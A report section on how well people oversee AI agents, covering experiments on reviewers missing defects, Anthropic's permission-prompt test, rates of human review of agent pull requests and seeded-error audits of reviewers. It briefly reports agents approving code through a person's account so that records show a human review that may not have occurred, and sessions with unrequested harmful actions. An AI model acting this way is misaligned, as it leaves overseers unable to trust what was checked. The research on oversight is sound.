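More recent experiments test whether the same problems appear when people check language models' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills each used a coding agent for six tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

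Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers taking the same shortcut of assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The fix rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier work turned out. Practice with the tasks may explain part of that improvement.

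A visible failure seems to sharpen people's attention only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but the group with a task in between had only six people. The result would fit complacency, with one success enough to restore trust. If something similar happens with logs, a reviewer who finds a mistake in entry 12 may read entry 13 closely but be no more careful than before by entry 30.

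Rarity can't explain these misses, because a third of the tasks had a silent defect. Other studies find similar reliance on language models in different kinds of work:

- In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people answered reasoning questions with an optional chatbot. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they got 46% right without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Faulty answers lowered accuracy even when the researchers varied the time pressure and the incentives.
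- NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The largest of these experiments tested blocking approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

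Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures also show how many commands were stopped by both.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check got wrong were apparently hard for people to judge too.

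The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Turan's model assumes such a decline, and several of the causes could produce it, including complacency and the rarity of dangerous prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50, some of the decline would come from differences between testers rather than time spent reviewing.

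Anthropic also published figures from ordinary use, in which users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. A 3% rejection rate is weak evidence of inattention on its own. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

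In contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan arrives at a natural pause, describes the work in words and covers choices the user has opinions on. Users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone. But it shows that people often object when the agent asks them about something they can judge.

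There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of human reviewers in general:

- The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work.
- Anthropic was arguing for its product. It published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers.
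- The 89% covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms, which was 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' work.

Anthropic supports its case with real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

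Even with these limits, the experiment's results are a serious problem for anyone who relies on frequent prompts. In the example of the purchasing agent's non-refundable filter order, acting without asking costs $100 on average. Asking first costs $53 if the approver catches half the errors, but $89 at a catch rate of 13.6% and $98 at 5%. If approvers' catch rate fell as the testers' did, a question that came after 50 others would save the company only $2.

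### What changes when the review comes later

Reviewing logs later avoids interrupting the reviewer. A permission prompt usually appears when the person wants to get on with something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff typically reported quickly dismissing alerts that came at such moments. One said that they open a patient's chart "with a very specific goal", so an unrelated alert isn't a priority. A reviewer who sits down to read the log has set that time aside. Research on complacency also predicts that people check better when no other task competes for their attention. This is only indirect evidence for deferring review, and uninterrupted reviewers still face the problem that errors are rare.

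A later review also lets the reviewer read related entries together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. In one scenario, the user says an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer connects it to the earlier step.

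| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with related events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

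Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the related events may have helped further. After adjustment, people did 7.9 percentage points better with the linked events than with the full log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Hossain and colleagues tested approvals before the action, and half of their requests were unsafe, so the results don't show how well people would review 400 mostly harmless entries afterward.

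*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on reviewing finished work. In one of its three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that an agent had already found on the web. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

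These people had no other work to do at the same time, errors were common, and they spent five to nine minutes on each wrong answer. They still missed at least a third of the errors. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. In a final study, a redesigned display based on the list of requirements helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. Deferring a review therefore doesn't solve automation bias by itself.

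Another difference is that the agent has already acted by morning. Rejecting a proposed order takes one click, but reversing a completed one may mean phoning the supplier, paying a $200 fee and explaining the change to colleagues, which gives the reviewer a reason to let a doubtful order stand. None of these experiments required the reviewer to undo something in the outside world, so they don't show how strong this pressure is.

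Knowing the outcome can also distort a reviewer's judgment. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as better when they read that it had turned out well. Suppose the purchasing agent guessed the filter size correctly. A reviewer who sees that the filters fit may approve the guess, although the agent will guess again next time. If the same reviewer had needed to approve the order in advance, they would have seen only an unchecked assumption.

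On the other hand, a bad outcome, such as the supplier's one-inch confirmation, can alert a reviewer to an error they would have missed in a proposal. Deferred review should do best on mistakes that have become visible by morning, and worst on risky choices that happened to work. This prediction seems sound, but a company would need to test it by showing reviewers the same decisions from its own log with and without their results.

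Finally, nothing forces anyone to read the log, whereas blocking approval at least requires a click. If a deferred reviewer catches 40% of the errors they read, about the lowest rate in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, they have to read 34% of the bad entries to match the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. The purchasing agent's reviewer reads all the flagged entries, so they easily exceed that rate there. But they read only 20 of the 380 routine entries, where they would catch about 2% of the errors.

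## Whether people read the record in practice

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often companies read their agents' decision logs. The closest evidence comes from code review, in which a developer examines a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, records who commented on each pull request, who approved it and when somebody merged it.

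In both code review and deferred review of decision logs, the agent has usually finished its work before a person looks at it. The main difference is that a pull request normally changes nothing until someone merges it, while deferred review holds nothing up. Figures from code review therefore probably overstate how much of a decision log people would read. On the other hand, a log entry about printer paper takes much less effort to read than a page of code.

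### What reviewers catch in people's code

Even before agents wrote code, reviewers found fewer serious errors than their teams expected. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers at Microsoft review code, classified 570 review comments by hand and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. People said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects, but only a small share of the comments concerned defects, and those were mostly about minor slips in logic. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change and its context is the key to a review, and that the tools of the time did little to help reviewers do this. People reviewing an agent's purchasing log may likewise correct delivery dates but rarely ask whether the company needs a year-long contract.

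Code review seems to improve software. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three open-source projects and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after each release. They adjusted for other likely causes of defects, such as the size and complexity of the code. They estimated that parts of a program had up to two extra defects where many changes had skipped review, and up to five where reviewers had participated little. The share of changes reviewed helped explain the number of defects in only two of the four releases, so how much reviewers engage with a change seems to matter as well as whether a review took place. Teams that discuss changes carefully may also write better code, so review may not explain the whole difference.

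Reviewers also pay more attention to whatever comes first. GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, and Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, found that earlier files received more comments across 219,476 pull requests. They then ran an experiment in which they switched the positions of files containing two types of defect. Position made no difference for one type. For the other, the odds that a participant found the defect were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the participants would find the defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

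Reviewers give each file less attention when a change is large. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%. If that effect is constant, ten more files lower the odds by about 60% (0.913^10 ≈ 0.40). In a purchasing log sorted by time, the evening's decisions would probably get more attention than those from the early morning, which is another reason to sort entries by consequence and undo deadline.

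Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Complicated files tend to attract both comments and bugs, so this doesn't mean that comments are useless. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how well people checked the code, and most research on agents' pull requests relies on it.

### How often people review agents' code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% were reviewed by AI tools alone, 10% by people alone, and 31% by both. The records therefore show people taking part in the review of about 16% of all the pull requests.

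People may have read more than 16%, because a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without a comment leaves no review in this data. The type of project also matters. Duma and colleagues separately compared agents' and people's pull requests within projects for which they had both.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| At least one person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
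| Only people took part (share of reviewed pull requests) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that instructed an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

In these projects, agents' work was slightly more likely than people's to get a review. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The 61.4% figure therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether the author was an agent.

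The last row of the table shows why the number of human comments can mislead. A comment such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure" is an instruction to an AI tool to tidy up the code, and someone can write it without reading the change. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classify as human review include "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

Among outside contributors, agents' work appears to be reviewed less often than people's. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compares 2,232 pull requests from contributors without permission to change the project themselves. People's pull requests received an outside review 82.7% of the time, compared with 63.6% for agents'. The gap remained after adjusting for the size of the change, whether it included tests, and the project's popularity. Including trusted members in the comparison may hide this difference, because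 projects may let them merge their own work without review.

The results also depend on whose account submits the work. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) counted merged pull requests that no person other than the author had commented on or reviewed.

| Who submitted the pull request | No response from another person |
|---|---|
| An agent, through its own account | 1.7% |
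| A person working with an agent | 79.0% |
| A person | 19.8% |

The difference between 1.7% and 79.0% is partly a matter of definition. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and then comments on the result. The comment counts as coming from another person if the agent submitted the fix through its own account, but not if it used the developer's account, because the developer is then considered the author.

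That can't explain why people working with agents got so much less outside feedback than people working without them. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may give agents the easy tasks, but they didn't test this. Among people working with agents, those who had written none of the project's existing code got the least scrutiny, though they would normally get the most. Their merged pull requests got no outside response 87% of the time, compared with 61% for those who had written the most. Some of these apparent newcomers may have been regular contributors with a second account, since the study didn't link accounts belonging to the same person.

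*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) likewise reports large differences between tools. Its researchers inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found that 79.1% showed neither a round of feedback nor edits by a reviewer. People had visibly influenced 29 of the 49 by GitHub Copilot but one of the 167 by OpenAI's Codex. A reviewer may read a good change and leave no feedback, so these figures don't show how many of the pull requests without visible influence somebody had read.

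### Fewer unreviewed changes, but who is the reviewer?

Projects have become more careful with agents' work since mid-2025. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to roughly the rate for people's own pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. The median time from opening an agent's pull request to merging it rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026.

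This is the most encouraging evidence that people will review agents' work once they have some experience with it. But it doesn't show whether the reviews were independent. Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review and averaged the results across projects for the whole period.

| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
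| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests that receive an independent human review depends on how the developer who started the agent is classified. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for people's pull requests. If the developer counts as the author, the agents' share is 25.4%. Independent review can therefore appear to have become more common or much rarer, and Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible.

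Who should review a decision log depends on the kind of error. An employee who told an AI purchasing agent to buy filters is well placed to notice that it bought the wrong ones. But if the employee gave the agent the wrong size, they will probably miss the mistake when they read the log. A company could have the employee who gave the instruction review most entries and someone else review the consequential ones.

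### Approvals that agents submit for people

A review recorded under a person's name may not have been done by a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead and one of three engineers. The company requires someone other than the author to approve each change. Excluding automatic updates, all 263 merges into the main version of its software between October 3 and 16, 2026 met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

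In some of these cases the agent relayed Manji's decision, and in others Manji left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which. For 57 of the 71, the change itself also showed signs that an agent had worked on it. GitHub's records still show one person approving another's work.

Large studies of GitHub could easily count such approvals as human reviews, so part of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found might come from agents that approve changes through people's accounts. Bashi AI is only one startup, and it used agents unusually heavily, so its case can't show how common this is.

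Asked whether they read and understood every changed line of agents' work, the other two engineers answered 3 and 4 out of 5. The one who answered 3 has agents read the change, run the tests and draft a review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. This should catch false alarms, but Manji points out that the engineer may miss whatever the agents missed.

Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. In one case, a test passed in the automatic checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine. Reviews were least useful when they only confirmed what the checks already showed. For the purchasing log, this suggests spending less time rereading the agent's explanation and more time looking up Building 2's filter size.

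A change can also go through without meeting the conditions of its approval. The first engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. If a log reviewer writes "fine, as long as the supplier confirms the size", the software should keep the entry open until the supplier confirms it.

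### Habituation or justified trust

*Habituation at the Gate* found that people approved agent pull requests more often as they gained experience reviewing them. It used 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The change is clearer when people's earliest reviews are compared with their latest.

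| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, reviewers commented but neither approved the change nor asked for a new version. About half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

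Its researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers got used to agents' work and inspected it less. They offer several pieces of evidence:

- Approval rose with a reviewer's experience and had little to do with the date, so a general improvement in agents doesn't easily explain it.
- The pull requests didn't get smaller, which would have made them easier to approve.
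- Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.
- The number of comments fell by 22%, and it fell most among reviewers whose approval rates had risen.

The last point is weaker than it looks. Reviewers mostly comment on problems, so if the code improved, they would approve more and comment less even if they read just as carefully. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that all four main agents received updates in 2025. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions or better tasks. The code would then improve as each reviewer gained experience, which would fit the pattern in the data.

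Review times are also hard to interpret. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers attribute this to longer queues and suggest that reviewers spent less time actively reading. But the figure includes the time before the reviewer opened the change, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, looked for signs of declining care in 10,104 comments. It measured how varied the words were, how predictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they proposed or asked for something. None of the four measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. Average comment length also barely changed, from 17.6 words among the earliest comments to 17.5 among the latest.

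This counts against the idea that reviewers gradually switch to empty remarks. It is compatible with reviewers becoming habituated in another way, still writing good comments on the changes they read but approving more of the others unread. Yu and colleagues did find that individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but not all in the same direction. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a company that waits for comments to become vague before checking on its reviewers may notice a problem too late.

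Suppose a reviewer of the purchasing log objects to 10 of every 100 entries in January and 5 of every 100 in July.

| What happened | Errors per 100 entries, January and July | Catch rate, January and July |
|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | 20, then 10 | 50%, then 50% |
| The reviewer became less careful | 20, then 20 | 50%, then 25% |

The reviewer's record is the same whether the agent improved or the reviewer became less careful. If the agent improved, the company can safely let the reviewer spend less time reviewing. If the reviewer became less careful, 15 errors per 100 entries now get through instead of 10. The company can only tell which happened by counting the errors separately.

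Some habituation seems likely, because people in laboratory studies check a system less when it is reliable. In the GitHub data, experienced reviewers approve more agent code, but the data don't show how many of the extra approvals are mistakes.

### What developers read instead

Interviews give a better idea of what happens between opening a change and approving it. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

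Most of the developers never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative while it was working. When developers did look at reasoning or action logs, they usually skimmed them. This may have been sensible, because they gave agents small, quick tasks and planned to check the results. They said much more about reviewing finished work, for which they relied on four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | When it fails |
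|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan and assume the agent followed it | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the error |
| Skim the code, the summary or the agent's reasons | The error is in a detail, or the summary omits it |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer can't recognize a mistake |

One developer said they looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. Another preferred test results because they were easier to review than the code. Several recognized that relying on tests works only if the tests are good, and one thought people should take full responsibility for reviewing the tests even if they never read the code. The experiment on silent defects showed that passing tests are a risky substitute for reading the code.

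Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for a prototype that a developer will throw away after a demonstration, and some developers said they let agents run freely on such work. They were more careful with existing products that had many connected parts. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer had to explain the code in meetings where other people made decisions that depended on it. A purchasing reviewer might also read more closely if they had to explain a few of the night's decisions to a colleague who would act on them.

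Reading every line isn't enough if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and thinking it "looked legit". A purchasing reviewer who knows nothing about fire safety could miss an uncertified hinge in the same way.

Corrections add to the review work. Several developers pointed out that an agent asked to fix one problem may change other things too, so they have to review everything again. If the purchasing agent corrects a filter order, the software should show the reviewer which fields changed, including any the reviewer didn't ask the agent to change.

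These interviews show how some experienced users work, but not how common each habit is. In a broader survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they decide whether an AI-written pull request deserves their time. Few would reject a change just because AI was used. Respondents wanted a limited scope, an explanation that fit the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. If these were missing, they said they might postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change.

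The survey relies on self-reports, and people may review less carefully than they say. But not all the behavioral evidence suggests neglect. The survey cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may ignore or skim many of the agents' changes and still work harder on the ones they discuss.

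### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have long reviewed some access to patient records only after the fact. A doctor who needs a patient's record urgently may not have permission to open it, so many record systems let staff override the restriction by giving a reason. The system opens the record immediately and logs the access for someone to check later. The hospital can't undo the access once an employee has read the record, so it relies on the later check to discourage misuse.

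Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied such a log from hospitals in central Norway in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). In one month, staff used the override about 295,000 times, on the records of more than half of roughly 99,000 patients. Over 40% of the system's users used the override at least once. At one minute per entry, checking them all would have taken more than 4,900 hours, or about a month's full-time work for 30 people.

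Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the override too often for it to count as an exception. They judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse because it was so large and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative. A preset reason takes one click and looks the same whether or not the access was proper. If the purchasing agent can bypass a spending rule by selecting "urgent", its log will probably fill with purchases marked urgent, and a reviewer won't be able to tell which ones really were.

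The log was still useful for working out which permissions the hospitals should change. Where staff had given informative reasons, Røstad and Edsberg could see what kinds of access people needed in their normal work. A company could use its agent's log the same way. If 150 of the month's overrides are for the same approved supplier, it should probably change the rule for that supplier so that reviewers can focus on the rest.

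Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre tried to make it unnecessary for people to read most access records. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), they observed that a hospital's database usually contains the reason for an access. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why the doctor opened the patient's record. Their software looked for such connections and identified which employees tended to treat the same patients. On data from the University of Michigan Health System, it could explain over 94% of accesses.

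These explanations are more trustworthy than the reasons staff select from a menu, because they come from records made for other purposes. But an appointment doesn't prove that the doctor had a good reason to read everything in the file. There can also be too many remaining accesses to read. The Michigan log contained about 4.5 million accesses from one week, so 6% would be around 270,000.

The method suits a purchasing log better because the log is much smaller. Software could match each order with a request from an employee, a low stock count or a scheduled repair, as long as the agent can't create or edit those records. If it matched 94% of the 400 entries, 24 would be left, and the reviewer could read them in 36 minutes. The reviewer would still need to check a random sample of the matched entries, because an order can match a repair request and still be wrong. For example, the agent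 may have bought a fire door hinge that lacks the certificate.

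## Testing whether a review is real, and repairing it

A manager or outside auditor can watch how a reviewer works, or measure how many errors the reviewer catches. Watching is easier because review software already records much of what a reviewer does. But a reviewer can look busy in those records and still miss that an order for a two-inch filter was confirmed as one-inch.

### Signs in the reviewer's activity

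| Sign | What looks suspicious | Innocent explanation | How it can look fine without real checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Two seconds on a long entry | The reviewer read it earlier, in another window | The entry stays open while the reviewer answers email |
| Approval streak | 200 approvals in a row | All 200 entries were correct | The reviewer objects to a delivery date now and then |
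| Questions asked | No questions for a month | The log already answers them | The reviewer asks the agent to explain and accepts any answer |
| Entries opened | The reviewer never opens the trace | The log already shows the supplier's confirmation | The reviewer opens everything and reads very little |

These signs are better at exposing a missing check than at confirming a real one. Most people need about half a minute to read 150 words, so a reviewer who signs off on an entry of that length after two seconds probably didn't read it all. But a sign-off after a minute doesn't show that the reviewer read carefully, because they could have spent that time on a phone call.

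Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for patterns across many reviews. They would worry if review time fell while the approval rate stayed the same, if review time didn't rise with the complexity of the work, or if the reviewer disagreed with the agent less and less. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. By these standards, it would be a warning sign if a reviewer spent the same 90 seconds on a paper order as on a year-long contract.

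These patterns are still ambiguous. Code reviewers approved more of agents' work as they gained experience, but the agents may simply have improved. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance, and that a measure tends to become less informative once people are judged by it. For example, if the company requires at least 60 seconds per entry, reviewers can comply by waiting. The extra time may not help either, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research in which longer compulsory search times didn't reduce misses in a difficult search task. It makes sense to use these patterns to decide which reviews to test first, and to judge the reviews by their catch rates.

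### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant seeded errors, known mistakes that somebody adds to the material to see whether the reviewer finds them. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. For the purchasing log, the procedure could look like this:

1. Collect real mistakes from old logs, especially ones that came to light late. If there are too few, copy a correct entry and change one fact.
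2. Change the supporting evidence to match. A planted size error needs a supplier's confirmation with the wrong size, because that is where a reviewer would find a real one.
3. Add the entry to the reviewer's screen only. It shouldn't reach the order system, the permanent log or the agent's notes, where the agent might act on it.
4. If the reviewer objects, reveal the plant at once, before anyone phones the supplier. Reveal missed plants at the end of the session.
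5. Record the type of error, and whether the entry appeared as flagged or routine.

Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of planted errors. The reviewer should know that the company plants errors, but not where. This is fairer than secret testing, which reviewers would probably find out about anyway after the first planted error.

Suppose the company plants two errors a night for ten nights and the reviewer finds seven of the 20, which is 35%. A standard 95% interval for the true catch rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

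(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate (0.35), n is the number of planted errors (20) and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 18% to 57%. The reviewer may be missing four errors in five or fewer than half. If the reviewer found 35 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 45%, but at two a night that would take 50 nights.

Small tests are therefore a poor basis for comparing people. If one reviewer finds seven of 20 errors and a colleague finds 11, the colleague may well be no better, since two equally good reviewers would differ by at least four about a quarter of the time. A pass mark has the same problem. A reviewer who catches half of all errors in the long run will find fewer than ten out of 20 on 41% of tests, so a company that retrains everyone who scores below ten will often retrain someone who meets its standard.

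Even a rough catch rate makes a review's ordinary results easier to interpret. Suppose the same reviewer found three real errors during those ten nights. At a catch rate of 35%, the entries they read probably contained about nine (3/0.35). Uncertainty in the catch rate alone means the total could be anywhere from five to 17. These estimates assume the real errors were as easy to notice as the planted ones.

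Planting errors also changes how well the reviewer catches them. The 20 routine entries that the reviewer reads at random each night include a misfiled one about every ten nights. If the company adds one planted error each night, errors become roughly ten times as common, and people notice common errors more easily than rare ones. The reviewer therefore probably catches a larger share of errors during the test than before it, and the improvement may not last if the company stops planting them.

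The company also has to count false objections, because a reviewer who objected to everything would find every planted error. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of how well someone tells good items from bad ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of bad entries the reviewer objects to, F is the share of good entries they object to, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that before the company introduces planted errors, H is 35% and F is 5%, which makes d′ 1.26. Afterward, H is 60% and F is 16%, which makes d′ 1.25. The reviewer catches far more errors but is no better at recognizing them, only quicker to object. That may still be a good trade if a false objection costs a five-minute phone call and a missed error costs thousands of dollars.

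### Evidence from airport X-ray screening

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale for years. Threat image projection inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was fictional, and the software records what share of these images each screener detects. Under European Union rules, many airports take screeners with low scores off the job until they have retrained and passed a test.

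Making planted test cases realistic is a persistent difficulty. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat was oddly placed, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would leave it in such an obvious spot. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was projected into a bag. An order for 200,000 filters planted in a purchasing log would be a similarly unrealistic test.

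At that airport, screeners detected 88% of the planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate detection of real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The effect of realism alone may be modest. If screeners caught all of the 34% that were unrealistic, they still caught about 82% of the rest. But real threats are much rarer than planted ones, and may not resemble anything in the image library.

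The scores seem more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on planted threats also do better on a certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues also calculated how often screeners missed each threat image across all the bags it appeared in. A company could calculate the same rate for each planted error, retire the errors everyone finds, and avoid giving one reviewer an easier set than another.

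Planted threats may also improve detection, but apparently only of similar threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, only 10% of the ordinary displays contained the target, a T among Ls. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

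In the next experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. The more often one letter appeared in the planted displays, the more the students improved at finding it. When all the planted displays contained the same letter, the students got neither better nor measurably worse at finding the other one.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested a reason. Planted displays raised detection from 68% to 76%, but the students didn't inspect more of the screen before giving up. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the planted displays. This fits an older result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, where frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images didn't help them find a rare gun.

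A purchasing company that plants only wrong filter sizes could therefore see its catch rate rise while its reviewer still misses every uncertified hinge. It should plant many kinds of error, report the catch rate for each kind, and reserve some kinds for occasional tests. It can also count how many errors found in other ways, such as through returned goods or disputed invoices, the reviewer had approved. None of these studies used written logs, where errors look less alike, so the effect there could be weaker or stronger.

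### Second readings and other remedies

If the catch rate is low, the company has several ways to try to raise it, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

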